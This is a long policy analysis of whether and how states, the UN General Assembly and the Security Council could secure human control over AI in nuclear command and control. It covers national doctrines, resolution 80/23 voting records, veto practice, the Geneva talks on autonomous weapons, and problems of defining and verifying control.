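| Russia | The president, under a doctrine published in November 2024 | No promise cited in resolution 80/23, which it opposed |
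| India | Political leaders in the Nuclear Command Authority, under a doctrine published in 2003 | No promise cited; its envoys declined to discuss the subject with Saalman |
| Pakistan | The National Command Authority, chaired by the prime minister | No promise cited in 2025; told the Security Council in November 2026 that decisions on use must remain under human control |
| Israel | No public account; it has never confirmed its arsenal | No promise cited; it opposed the resolution |
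| North Korea | Kim Jong Un, under a law of 2022 | No promise cited; the same law provides for an "automatic" strike if its command system is in danger |

A doctrine that gives the decision to a president or a council implies human control over the final order. Other states cannot tell from it how far software may shape the warnings those leaders receive, or what happens if an attack kills them.

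Russia would have to address the second point. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if a nuclear attack destroyed the leadership, and a Russian commander said in 2011 that it was still in service. Former Soviet officers have said that the leadership would switch the system on in a crisis, sensors would check for nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the high command, and a small crew in a deep bunker would then decide whether to launch. If that is still how it works, Russia could truthfully say that people control a launch, although the crew would have very little information.

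Pakistan has gone furthest of the five. Its ambassador called human control "most critical in the nuclear domain", according to Geo News. India has more reason than most to answer, because missiles between the two countries would arrive within minutes. Each would benefit from knowing that the other does not let software respond. A joint statement by India and Pakistan would reduce the danger of an automated response between them more directly than any agreement between the United States and China, but it is unlikely soon given their relations since the conflict of May 2025.

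Israel cannot promise to keep people in control of weapons that it does not admit to having, but it could endorse a general principle that people must decide on any use of nuclear weapons. A promise from North Korea would be meaningful only if its government also explained or repealed the provision for an automatic strike.

China already made its promise in Lima, but its officials now use broader language. In October 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the Chinese foreign ministry's head of arms control, told the General Assembly's First Committee that "relevant weapons systems must remain under human control". He did not specify which systems were relevant, according to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026). Restating the promise and naming nuclear weapons would require no concession beyond those China made in Lima.

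### Promises that nobody can check

The obvious objection is that outsiders cannot tell whether a government is keeping its word. Satellite images cannot show what software a state uses, and no state will open its command centres to a rival. Kimball, who supports a commitment, points out that states have no agreed definition of human control, no common rules and no way of holding one another to account.

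Supporters can reply that the UN routes have the same defect, because they too would rely on what the nuclear-armed states chose to report. Dealing directly with each other has one advantage, which is that the states can privately trade information they would never give to the UN. American and Russian officers could, for example, describe how a warning passes from a sensor to the president, without disclosing code or locations, and ask each other what would happen if two sensors disagreed. The answers would reveal whether the other side had thought about the question, though they would not amount to verification.

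A promise without follow-up could even do harm. A president who believed that the other side's warning system was carefully managed might put less effort into his own crisis communications. That is a reason to attach talks to the promise, as Kimball and the Nuclear Threat Initiative both propose, but not a good reason to refuse it.

### Promises that a government can drop

A leader's promise may not outlast the leader or the next crisis. In January 2022 the five permanent members jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later and began making nuclear threats. Putin nevertheless endorsed the same sentence again in Shenzhen. The declaration probably lasted because it required so little of the states that made it.

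Binding treaties have not proved much more durable. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired early in 2026, and Trump declined Putin's offer to keep observing its main limits during negotiations. But for years the treaty let each side inspect the other's forces and receive data about them, which a one-sentence promise does not do. Its history is therefore a poor argument against law, though it shows that a legal text cannot keep rivals cooperating once they stop wanting to.

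A promise of human control would be harder to withdraw openly than a limit on warheads, because the government would be announcing that software might launch its weapons. That would frighten its allies and its own citizens as well as its rivals. The promise is more likely to erode quietly, with engineers automating one step after another while ministers repeat it in good faith. Governments could slow this by writing the promise into military orders and regularly reviewing their systems, since officers would then have to justify each change under their own rules.

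Putting the promise in writing would also help. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami. A joint text repeating the Lima sentence would commit Trump's government to it by name. It would also leave Russia as the only permanent member without a comparable commitment on record in resolution 80/23 or since. The new three-power dialogue would be a natural place to ask Russia for one.

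### Promises that leave everyone else out

States without nuclear weapons don't take part in these meetings, and neither do India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. They can't propose wording, and they learn the results from press briefings that sometimes conflict, as they did after Shenzhen. Some will suspect that the great powers prefer private understandings because these let them define human control to suit their existing practices. Pakistan wants forums with universal participation, and might refuse to join a text the permanent members drafted without it.

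A promise limited to the three largest powers would also have practical drawbacks. It would do nothing about a false alarm between India and Pakistan, whose leaders would have less time to correct it than those in Washington or Moscow, and it would leave out the allies that host or staff parts of the American warning network, whose officers might notice a problem that the negotiators had missed.

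The first promise need not include every nuclear-armed state. The 2022 paper came from three governments, and China endorsed part of its substance two years later. The nuclear-armed states could publish a common sentence and invite others to adopt it. India or Pakistan could then do so in its own name, without accepting the NPT's categories. China might support that approach, since Sun listed "inclusive consultation" among China's principles for military AI and backed a UN role in developing rules. The same governments could also report to the General Assembly each year on what they had discussed. They have shown no sign of wanting to. Their October meeting in New York, held alongside the Assembly's disarmament committee, became public only because diplomats told a journalist about it.

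## The case that national policy is enough

Defenders of national policy argue that each nuclear-armed government can secure human control through its own doctrine, law and training, and that an international rule would add little or get in the way. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all say that people must stay in control of their nuclear weapons, but all four voted against resolution 80/23, in which the General Assembly demanded human control. The First Committee adopts many texts without a vote, but these four states asked for one on this text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*.

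### Four votes, different reasons

France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered on 31 October 2025 for all three Western powers, devotes three sentences to the draft on AI. The governments said that they could not support the draft, that it did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, and that they stood by their commitment to human control. They did not complain about secrecy, definitions or the Assembly's authority. Three days later the American delegate referred the Committee back to this statement and added nothing about the draft.

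The lack of attention to AI's benefits is a weak reason for voting against the draft, because other governments made the same complaint and did not vote against it. Australia voted in favour while asking for more balance. Switzerland also voted in favour, although it wanted more on how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, and Japan abstained, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Egypt regretted that Mexico had made the draft much less ambitious in search of agreement and that the nuclear-weapon states had still refused to support it. The three powers probably also disliked the Assembly making demands about their command systems at all, but they did not say so.

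Russia gave fuller reasons the day before the vote, recorded in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Its delegate called it counterproductive to separate AI in nuclear systems from strategic stability, the wider balance of forces that discourages either side from attacking first. He said states with nuclear weapons should be the main participants in talks on the subject because the issues are extremely sensitive. He also called the draft premature because governments have not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means, so any commitment would be speculative and open to varied interpretations.

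The United States also objects more broadly to international rules on AI, but it stated that objection elsewhere. At the Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI. That autumn, the American delegation used similar words against the Assembly's separate resolution on military AI, warning of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control", according to the Arms Control Association. France and the United Kingdom did not oppose that resolution, so they evidently accept some UN work on military AI.

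Russia does not reject a UN role in AI. In late November 2026 the General Assembly's economic committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. The draft leaves out military uses, according to Коммерсантъ's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the United States and the European Union objected to it. A sponsor hoping to win over the opponents of resolution 80/23 would therefore have to address Russia and the three Western opponents separately. A paragraph on the benefits of AI would answer the Western states' stated complaint but none of Russia's objections. Agreed definitions would meet one of those objections, but would not address Washington's dislike of global governance.

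### Better warning and more time

The military argument for AI starts with the number of ambiguous signals that warning officers have to judge. In 1980 two US senators, Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, reported that officers had needed to evaluate 147 signals as possible attacks in the previous eighteen months, or nearly two a week. Sensors have since improved, but they also produce far more data, and some new weapons are harder to track. A simple program can estimate where a traditional warhead will land because it follows a predictable arc, but a hypersonic glider can turn during flight, so software has to keep revising the estimate.

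If software that learns from past readings could quickly dismiss many ambiguous signals, officers could spend their few minutes on the rest, and the president would be less likely to have to decide on weak evidence.

US Strategic Command has argued along these lines. General Anthony Cotton, who then led it, told a defence intelligence conference in October 2024 that AI would improve the command's decision-making but must never make the decisions itself. He also called for research into unexpected behaviour by AI models and how they might indirectly enter nuclear decisions. He later promised the Senate faster decision-making, and his successor said AI was integral to the command's data analysis. These statements give a general direction, but neither general identified which programs the command will put into the warning system, or what an officer must check before passing on their results.

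The benefit is plausible, but it comes with a drawback that its advocates seldom mention. Suppose a new filter removed nine in ten of the ambiguous signals that Hart and Goldwater counted. Officers would face about ten a year instead of a hundred and could examine each one more carefully. But those ten would be the ones the software had failed to filter out, so they would look more like a real attack than the average false signal did before. Officers would also have less practice at dismissing false alarms. Good exercises and access to the raw sensor data could make up for this, and a national command can order both without anyone else's permission.

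This is a reason to reject a ban on AI in warning systems, which the Assembly did not ask for, but not to reject human control, which Cotton himself endorsed. Switzerland, which supported the resolution, made a more precise criticism. It abstained on the paragraph about technical flaws because the wording seemed to confuse general computer risks with AI-specific ones and might imply that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. In the American system, at least, several people would still stand between such an error and a launch.

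### Wording, secrecy and uncertainty

Opponents of a rule have better grounds for worrying about how lawyers might later read it. The first paragraph of resolution 80/23, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), demands control and oversight over command, control and communications systems as a whole. Software that blocks a cyberattack or reroutes a message may have to act within a fraction of a second, before any person could approve it. One government could say that it controls such software because people designed it, tested it and can switch it off, and another could reply that control requires a person to approve each action.

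That disagreement matters little in a recommendation, but in a binding Security Council resolution the same words could expose a state to accusations of breaking the law for using a tool that made its communications safer. But this is an argument for careful drafting. A rule limited to the decision to use nuclear weapons and the order that carries it out would not restrict cyber defence. The three Western powers have also made a broader promise of human control over all actions "critical to informing" a decision on use, and they don't appear to regard it as a ban on useful software.

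Secrecy is a strong argument against publishing technical details. An enemy who knew how a program distinguished a missile from a reflection could design decoys to fool it or poison its training data. An enemy who knew which messages the system rerouted automatically could try to overload the alternative routes. No sensible government would publish either. But a government can publish which decisions it reserves for people, as several already do, without helping anyone attack the software. In resolution 80/23, the Assembly asked for voluntary information and made an exception for national security, so secrecy is a better argument against inspections than against the resolution.

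Some defenders of nuclear deterrence add that a rival should not know exactly how a state would respond to an attack. The United Kingdom is deliberately vague about when and on what scale it would use nuclear weapons. An attacker who knew that the president would always deliberate for an hour might plan to destroy the president's missiles within that hour. None of the four governments used this argument when explaining its vote.

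It also conflates two kinds of uncertainty. A rival can be unsure what a president would decide but sure that a person would decide it. Uncertainty about whether software might launch missiles by itself is much more dangerous, because in a crisis it gives the rival a reason to strike first or to attack the computers. A rule could reduce uncertainty about the software without making the president's decision easier to predict, provided that it did not prescribe how long leaders must deliberate.

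### Whether the General Assembly is the wrong place

Russia's preference for talks among nuclear-armed states makes some sense, since those states run the systems and can tell each other more in private. Australia, which voted for the resolution, likewise said that the nuclear-weapon states are ultimately responsible for managing the risks. The American delegate told the Committee that the obstacle to nuclear disarmament was China and Russia's failure to engage in meaningful arms control, "not a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements".

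The argument's weakness is that its preferred alternative has produced so little. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, reviewed in July 2026, found no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on putting the principle of human control into practice. The three-power dialogue announced in Shenzhen might change that. Mexico's text did not compete with such talks, since it created no new body and required no extra budget. RSIS, a research institute in Singapore, regards the resolution as a platform for continuing dialogue on the human role in nuclear command (RSIS, 2026).

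Russia's complaint about definitions also applies to its own preferred method, small meetings of nuclear-armed states. If governments can't promise human control until they agree on what it means, the states at those meetings would have to settle the definition first. Russia has not proposed one for them and has objected to several candidates. In a submission to the UN on military AI, it accepted human control as an important constraint but opposed putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that the term has no clear definition in international law.

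### What the national rules require

The Arms Control Association quotes the main policies of the three Western powers. All of them keep people in charge of nuclear use, but they cover different steps and have different legal force.

| Text | What it requires | Whom it binds | How it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | The Defense Department and armed forces, as government policy | A later administration can replace it |
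| Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal year 2025 | AI should not compromise the principle that people must take positive action to execute the president's decisions on nuclear use | The US government, as a statement of policy in law | Congress can amend it in another act |
| US national report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | A human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing those decisions | No one in law; it reports current policy to other states | The administration can revise it alone |
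| UK Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy, June 2022 | "Human political control" of nuclear weapons at all times, whatever AI the strategic systems use | The Ministry of Defence and armed forces, as government policy | Ministers can revise it without a vote in Parliament |
| French commitment of August 2022, cited again in France's national report for the 2026 NPT conference | Human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on use | The French government, politically | The government can revise it alone |

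Section 1638 is the only one of the five that a legislature enacted, but it is narrower than the posture review. Its principle covers how people carry out the president's decision, but not how software informs him beforehand. The section also says that AI should not compromise the functioning of weapons or the validation of commanders' messages. Congress wrote "should", attached no penalty and forbade no spending. An official who ignored the section would answer to superiors and congressional committees, but probably not to a court.

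Congress could have gone further. In 2023 members of both houses introduced a bill to deny federal money to any autonomous system that launched nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but it did not become law. Congress does use its spending power this way on other nuclear questions, and recent defence acts have barred the Pentagon from spending money to cut the land-based missile force below 400 or to lower its alert level. American law therefore protects the number and readiness of those missiles more firmly than the human role in launching them.

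The British wording is usefully different from the American because "political" control implies that an elected leader decides, while a human "in the loop" could be any operator. The prime minister also writes sealed instructions for the commanders of the missile submarines in case an attack destroys the government, so even then a person will have made or delegated the choice. The British phrase is less useful on early warning, because a prime minister could keep full political control of the weapons while relying on a threat assessment that no officer had independently checked.

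Under a 1996 French decree on responsibilities for the nuclear forces, now part of the defence code, the president gives the order to use nuclear weapons and the chief of the defence staff has it carried out. The decree binds the armed forces more firmly than a political promise, but the government could change it by another decree, without a vote in parliament. Like the British policy, it identifies who decides but does not regulate the software that informs the decision.

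### A policy that changes without notice

Critics can object that a government could quietly abandon any of these policies, as it could a promise to another state, or leave it out of the next policy document. Even small changes of wording can be hard to interpret. The 2022 posture review covered "all actions critical to" informing and executing a decision, but in 2026 the Trump administration dropped that phrase and added "in all cases". The new version could be stricter, because it has no exception for less important actions, or looser, because having one person somewhere in the process might be enough to satisfy it.

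Some evidence supports the view that national policy is enough. Biden's government wrote the 2022 policy, Congress endorsed a version of it in the 2025 defence act, and Trump's government reaffirmed it in May 2026 while rejecting much else that Biden's had said about AI. Officers also have reasons to keep people in charge, because they would be blamed for an accident and have trained for decades under rules that require two people to act. International law does not solve the problem of secret policy changes, since a state could also breach a treaty in secret.

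An international rule would still make an open withdrawal harder, since a government would have to explain itself to other states as well as to its own legislature. A national law could have some of the same effect. Congress could turn section 1638 into a ban on spending and require the Pentagon to report, in secret if necessary, each time it gave software a new role in warning or communications. A later Congress could repeal the ban, but not without a public vote. Britain and France could require similar reports to the parliamentary committees that oversee defence. These measures would be compatible with every objection the three governments have raised to resolution 80/23.

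### What rivals can rely on

Neither Moscow nor Washington has any particular reason to believe the other's statements about human control. National policies work better where outsiders can compare them with budgets, hearings and audits. The United States told the 2026 NPT conference that it routinely publishes its nuclear security policies, citing that year's defence and security strategies. Russian analysts can also read what American generals tell Congress about AI. American analysts have much less Russian material, so relying only on national policies would give Russia better information than the United States would get.

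The nuclear-armed states also disagree about how much openness they owe each other. In the debate where Russia explained its vote, China's delegate opposed uniform standards for nuclear transparency and said each country should take such measures voluntarily, according to its own conditions. A country with a small arsenal may fear that openness will help a stronger rival find and destroy its weapons. National policy allows for such differences, but it also lets a government make reassuring statements without publishing anything others could use to check them.

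Defenders of national policy can fairly reply that a UN rule without inspections would leave rivals in much the same position. But it would give states a common text. The Russian, British and American promises currently use different words for different steps, and no state has to explain the differences.

### Other states' systems

The most serious limit of national policy is that it cannot prevent a false alarm in another country's system. Defenders answer that good policies spread by example. In its 2022 strategy, the United Kingdom encouraged other nuclear-weapon states to make similar commitments. Paul Dean, the American official who invited China and Russia to do the same in 2024, called human control "an extremely important norm of responsible behaviour", according to The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*.

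China affirmed the principle of human control in Lima, and several other governments have since addressed it. In February 2026 India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". Russia's national report for the 2026 NPT conference says that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", under strict oversight by the highest leadership. Pakistan has supported human control in a submission to the UN. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now made statements on human control, and the Arms Control Association lists none from Israel or North Korea.

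This record helps the defenders less than it first appears, because national policies and UN texts have developed together. India and Russia made their statements after the Assembly had urged nuclear-weapon states, in resolution 80/23, to publish such policies and inform relevant forums about them. The timing doesn't prove that the resolution prompted either statement, and Russia had told other governments to vote against it. But three of the resolution's opponents, France, Russia and the United States, have now found it useful to describe their policies on human control to an international conference, which is close to what the Assembly asked of them. Pakistan's statement was a reply to an Assembly resolution on military AI.

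## Whether the veto rules out action by the Council

All five permanent members have endorsed human control over nuclear use in some form, yet four of them voted against resolution 80/23. The General Assembly adopted the resolution despite their votes, but any one of them could veto the same text in the Security Council.

A permanent member can defeat a draft by voting against it. Other governments that expect a veto may never submit the draft, or may reword it until no permanent member objects. Only vetoes that are cast leave a public record, so their number is a poor measure of the veto's effect.

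No state is known to have tabled a Council draft on AI in NC3, and none has been vetoed. Fear of a veto may have deterred sponsors, but there are also simpler explanations. None of the six governments that submitted resolution 80/23 has a seat on the Council in 2026, and a similar draft would probably have failed in the Council even without a veto.

### Counting votes on a text like resolution 80/23

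A Council resolution needs nine votes. The table shows how the Council's 2026 and 2027 members voted in the First Committee on 31 October 2025, according to the UN General Assembly's record. The membership comes from the United Nations' *Five countries elected to serve on UN Security Council* and its later announcement, *General Assembly Holds Election of Non-permanent Members of Security Council*.

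| Vote on the whole text | Council of 2026 | Council of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | Bahrain, Colombia, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia, Panama, Somalia (6) | Austria, Bahrain, Colombia, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Kyrgyzstan, Liberia, Trinidad and Tobago, Zimbabwe (8) |
| Against | France, Russia, United Kingdom, United States (4) | The same four |
| Abstained | China, Denmark, Greece, Latvia, Pakistan (5) | China, Latvia, Portugal (3) |
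| Short of nine by | 3 | 1 |

In 2026 the draft would get six votes in favour, three short of the nine it needs. The four votes against it would not count as vetoes, since the UN uses that word only when a permanent member's vote defeats a draft that has at least nine votes in favour. To reach nine, a sponsor would need to persuade three of the five abstainers to vote in favour, including at least one of the NATO members Denmark, Greece and Latvia.

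Some of the six supporters also gave only partial support. Liberia abstained in the separate votes on AI's technical flaws and on returning to the subject in 2026, and Somalia has no recorded vote on either. Only Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Panama voted yes all three times.

The draft's prospects look better in the Council of 2027. Austria, one of the six governments that submitted the text, takes a seat in January, and three of the other four new members also voted for it. The draft would still be one vote short of the nine it needs, but it would reach nine if China, Latvia or Portugal voted yes instead of abstaining. The four opponents would then have to decide whether to veto it or abstain.

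Votes in the Assembly are an imperfect guide to votes in the Council. A small country may support a recommendation alongside 115 others in the Assembly, but hesitate in the Council when a permanent member it relies on for aid or security is lobbying the fifteen governments one by one. A state may also be less opposed in the Council than its Assembly vote suggests. Russia and the United States voted against the Assembly's broader resolution on military AI in 2025, yet both abstained in December 2026 when the Council adopted resolution 2840 on medical care, which included mild language on AI. France and the United Kingdom have not cast a veto since 1989, so a no vote from either in the Assembly is weak evidence that it would veto a similar draft in the Council.

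### Counting votes on a narrower text

A sponsor could drop most of resolution 80/23 and keep only the principle that China and the United States affirmed in Lima in 2024, "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The text would then not cover early warning or communications. No UN body has voted on these words alone. The resolution's preamble quotes the affirmation, and there was no separate vote on that paragraph. This is only weak evidence that no government strongly objected to it, because governments that planned to vote against the whole resolution had little reason to ask for a separate vote.

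The next count is therefore an estimate, based on what governments have said and how they voted on the broader text.

| Members | Reason to expect a yes | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of resolution 80/23 | They voted for a broader demand | 6 | 8 |
| China | It agreed to the words in 2024 | 1 | 1 |
| Pakistan | It asked the Council for human control over nuclear decisions in November 2026 | 1 | Not a member |
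| Running total | | 8 | 9 |
| France, United Kingdom, United States | Their own policies already go further | 3 | 3 |
| Elected NATO members | They would probably follow their nuclear-armed allies | 3 | 2 |
| Russia | It says human judgement is decisive, but calls the terms undefined | 1 | 1 |

On these assumptions, a narrow text could win fourteen votes even without Russia's vote. In 2027 it could also pass with exactly nine if Russia and all the NATO members abstained. But Austria and Colombia joined in presenting resolution 80/23 partly as a step towards disarmament, and either might decline to support a text that omitted the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons". If one of them abstained, the sponsor would need a vote from a NATO country.

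A narrow text could therefore win enough votes, and whether it passed would depend mainly on Russia and the United States. The United States would be voting on wording that an American president had accepted, but its government opposes international control of AI. Russia would have to set aside its complaint that nobody has defined human control. Either country could abstain and explain why if it objected to the forum but not the principle.

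### Two Russian vetoes in 2024

On 24 April 2024, Russia vetoed an American and Japanese draft on nuclear weapons in outer space. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. The sponsors wanted the Council to affirm that states must not place nuclear weapons in orbit, and to urge them not to develop weapons designed for that purpose. Russia was already bound by the first duty under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, and President Putin had said that February that he opposed nuclear weapons in space.

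Russia blocked the draft anyway. American officials had recently accused it of developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites, which it denied, and its ambassador treated the draft as a political manoeuvre. Russia also wanted a ban on all weapons in space. It tabled its own draft in May, which received seven votes in favour and seven against, with one abstention. Three permanent members voted against it, but it would have failed without a veto because it was two votes short of the nine it needed.

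The April vote shows that a permanent member may reject even a rule it already accepts if it thinks the sponsor wants to embarrass it. Russia would see a draft on AI that dwelt on systems for launching retaliation after the leadership is dead as aimed at Perimeter, its Soviet-era launch system, whatever the sponsor intended. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on weapons of mass destruction in outer space by 167 votes to 4, according to the United Nations, with Russia among the four. The majority could thus isolate Russia, but it could only make a recommendation.

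The other veto, on 28 March 2024, ended the panel of experts that had monitored sanctions on North Korea since 2009. Again thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. Russia argued that the Council should also put a time limit on the sanctions themselves. Russia had another reason to end the panel, which had been investigating reports that North Korea was supplying it with weapons for the war in Ukraine.

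The panel needed a new mandate every year, so one veto was enough to close it at the end of April. The sanctions stayed in force because they had no end date. That October, eleven governments, including Japan, South Korea and the United States, set up a monitoring team outside the UN and without a Council mandate.

If a resolution on AI imposed a duty of human control with no end date, no permanent member could later end that duty by veto. But if the Council gave the committee monitoring the duty a fixed term, as it did in resolution 1540, any permanent member could end the committee by vetoing its renewal. A sponsor should therefore ask for a committee without a fixed term. The permanent members would have good reason to insist on a fixed term, however, and the sponsor might have to accept that the duty would remain in force after the committee ended.

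### Why the permanent members accepted resolution 2310

The Council has occasionally adopted texts that concern the permanent members' own nuclear weapons. On 23 September 2016, in resolution 2310, it called on all states to refrain from nuclear tests and urged governments that had not ratified the 1996 test-ban treaty to do so. Fourteen members voted in favour and Egypt abstained, complaining among other things that the text neglected disarmament.

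The permanent members were giving up very little. None of the five was known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1996, when China and France held their last ones. Eight days before the vote, the five had already said in a joint statement that a test would defeat the object and purpose of the treaty, and the Council took note of that statement in its resolution. They had also said that their programmes for maintaining existing warheads were consistent with the treaty, so the resolution did not threaten their weapons laboratories.

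The resolution's wording also mattered, because American senators, whose chamber had rejected the treaty in 1999, feared that President Obama would use the Council to impose it on the United States. His administration replied that the resolution would create no new legal obligation. The Council did not invoke Chapter VII, and the resolution's main paragraphs used "calls upon" and "urges".

A text on human control could follow the same pattern, since the permanent members say they already keep people in charge. But the five have not issued a joint statement saying so. Their existing promises differ in wording and scope, and a negotiation over a single sentence could easily stall.

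The five permanent members avoided that problem in 1995. Each declared separately that it would not use nuclear weapons against states without them, with conditions that differed between governments. The Council took note of all five declarations in resolution 984, adopted unanimously. It could do the same with national statements on AI without requiring any government to accept another's definition of control, but the resolution would leave their differences unresolved.

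Resolution 2310 also shows how little such a text may achieve. The test-ban treaty is still not in force, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The permanent members allowed the resolution to pass partly because they expected it to change little.

### Ways round a veto

The Charter and later practice give the other members several ways to act despite a permanent member's opposition, but none of these lets them impose a rule on that member.

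Council members can put AI in nuclear command and control on the agenda by a procedural vote, to which the veto does not apply. In January 2022, China and Russia voted against holding a public meeting on the Russian troops near Ukraine, but it went ahead because ten members voted for it. The same method would secure a briefing on nuclear command, but not a decision about it. Permanent members have sometimes tried to extend the veto with a "double veto", in which they first block a motion to treat a question as procedural and then veto the proposal itself. The Soviet Union stopped an inquiry into the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia this way in 1948. The practice has since fallen out of use, though a permanent member might revive it to block a proposal for a new body to examine nuclear command.

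Under Article 27 of the Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on how to settle it peacefully. Suppose faulty software led Russia and the United States to raise their nuclear alert levels and each blamed the other. If the Council treated this as a dispute, both would have to abstain from a vote recommending talks or an exchange of data, and the other thirteen members could supply the nine votes needed. The duty to abstain would not apply to a vote on a general text on AI, since no particular states would be in dispute. Even after an incident, either government could call the matter a "situation", which does not require abstention. Council members have rarely enforced the duty in recent decades.

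The Assembly can also take over a subject when the permanent members' disagreement stops the Council from acting on an apparent threat to peace. It gave itself this role in 1950 in the "Uniting for Peace" resolution. The United States had promoted the idea during the Korean War, after the Soviet delegate ended a boycott of the Council and could use the veto again. Any nine Council members or a majority of all UN members can call an emergency special session of the Assembly, and no permanent member can veto the request.

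In February 2022, eleven Council members voted to call an emergency special session of the General Assembly on Ukraine, although Russia voted against it. Within days the Assembly demanded by 141 votes to 5 that Russia withdraw its forces, but Russia did not. An emergency session would add even less on AI in nuclear command and control, because the Assembly has already adopted resolution 80/23 without one and can only make recommendations in any session. Such a session would be more useful after a near-launch, when it could bring all 193 members together within a day and put pressure on the governments involved.

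A newer procedure subjects each veto to public scrutiny. In April 2022 the Assembly adopted, without a vote, a proposal led by Liechtenstein to hold a debate within ten working days whenever a permanent member casts a veto. The Assembly need not adopt anything at the end of the debate. After vetoing a draft resolution on nuclear weapons in space, Russia had to defend its position before the full membership in May 2024. It did not change its vote, and its rival draft came before the Council two weeks later.

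The Assembly debate after a veto could be more awkward for a government that vetoed a text on human control, because it would have to explain why it opposed a principle it claims to follow. But a vote against the text would count as a veto only if the text had nine votes in favour. If members voted as they did on resolution 80/23, the text would fall short of nine in both the 2026 and 2027 Councils, so there would be no veto and no debate.

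### The power to block in Geneva

Turning to the disarmament meetings in Geneva may not help a government frustrated by the veto, because many of them work by consensus, which lets any participant block a decision. In November 2026, states met in Geneva to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Many wanted to open negotiations on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person choosing each one.

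Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday and, on the Saturday morning, refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The other states settled for a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its content and legal status open. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028.

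Accounts differ on who was responsible for the block. Løvold and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attribute it to both the United States and Russia, while Stanciuc attributes it to Russia. The lack of a recorded vote makes this harder to settle. In the Council, by contrast, a permanent member that blocks a draft has to vote against it in public and then face a debate in the General Assembly.

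That autumn 163 states had supported an Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That support did not help them in Geneva, where a single objection could block a decision. The Council's rule is less restrictive, because only five of its fifteen members can block a resolution alone. If sponsors took a rule on nuclear command to Geneva instead, Russia and the United States could still block it, and so could every other government taking part.

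The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" also resembles changes made to Council drafts, such as the removal of "interdict" from resolution 1540. But the rest of that resolution remained binding, whereas the objection in Geneva was to the purpose of the talks. Whether a compromise is worth making depends on which words the sponsor has to give up.

### Conditions for adopting a text

A binding duty to keep people in control of the use of nuclear weapons has little chance of passing at present, because Russia or the United States would probably veto it. A ban on sabotage by hackers and terrorists remains the most likely binding rule.

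A non-binding text on the decision to use nuclear weapons is a realistic aim for 2027. Its sponsor should first secure statements from all five permanent members, then ask the Council to take note of them, as the Council did in 1995 and 2016. France is well placed to begin because it chairs the five powers' regular talks and has already made the promise itself. The draft should not refer to any particular country's system. The sponsor would also have to keep the support of Austria and the other states that backed resolution 80/23, probably by including a sentence on disarmament in the preamble.

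The permanent members don't all have to vote for such a text. If China joined the eight Council members that supported resolution 80/23, the other four permanent members could abstain and the Council would still adopt it. Russia is the hardest of the four to predict. It said in 2026 that human judgement plays a decisive role, which gives it a reason not to vote against the principle, but its veto of a resolution on nuclear weapons in space shows that agreement on the principle may not be enough.

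## Whether human control can be defined and checked

The text with the best chance of adoption by the Security Council would cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Some governments have also endorsed broader wordings, which would cover the software that warns of an attack or transmits an order. A sponsor has to choose a wording and explain how to check whether a state is complying.

### Three wordings applied to four systems

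In 2024 China and the United States affirmed "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France, the United Kingdom and the United States had gone further in a 2022 paper, promising "human control and involvement" in all actions "critical to informing and executing" such decisions. In resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole.

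None of the three texts defines its terms. In ordinary English, people control a system if they can direct and stop it, they oversee it if they watch it and can step in, and they are involved in an action if they take some part in it. On this reading, the 2022 wording requires a person at every critical step, while a single supervisor watching several automated steps might satisfy the General Assembly's wording.

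The hardest case for any definition of human control is Perimeter, the retaliation system that the Soviet Union put on duty in 1985. Former officers say that once the leadership has switched it on, a bunker crew can order a launch if sensors detect nuclear explosions and contact with the high command is lost. The crew would fire command rockets, which fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the missiles below. Soviet designers also considered a version without a crew, but the leadership reportedly rejected it.

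Outsiders do not know how closely today's Perimeter system matches this account. ORF reproduces a comparison by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network, in which Russian sources describe AI as useful for planning retaliation. This does not show that Russia has put AI into Perimeter.

The table applies the ordinary reading of each wording to Perimeter, with and without a crew, and to three other uses of software.

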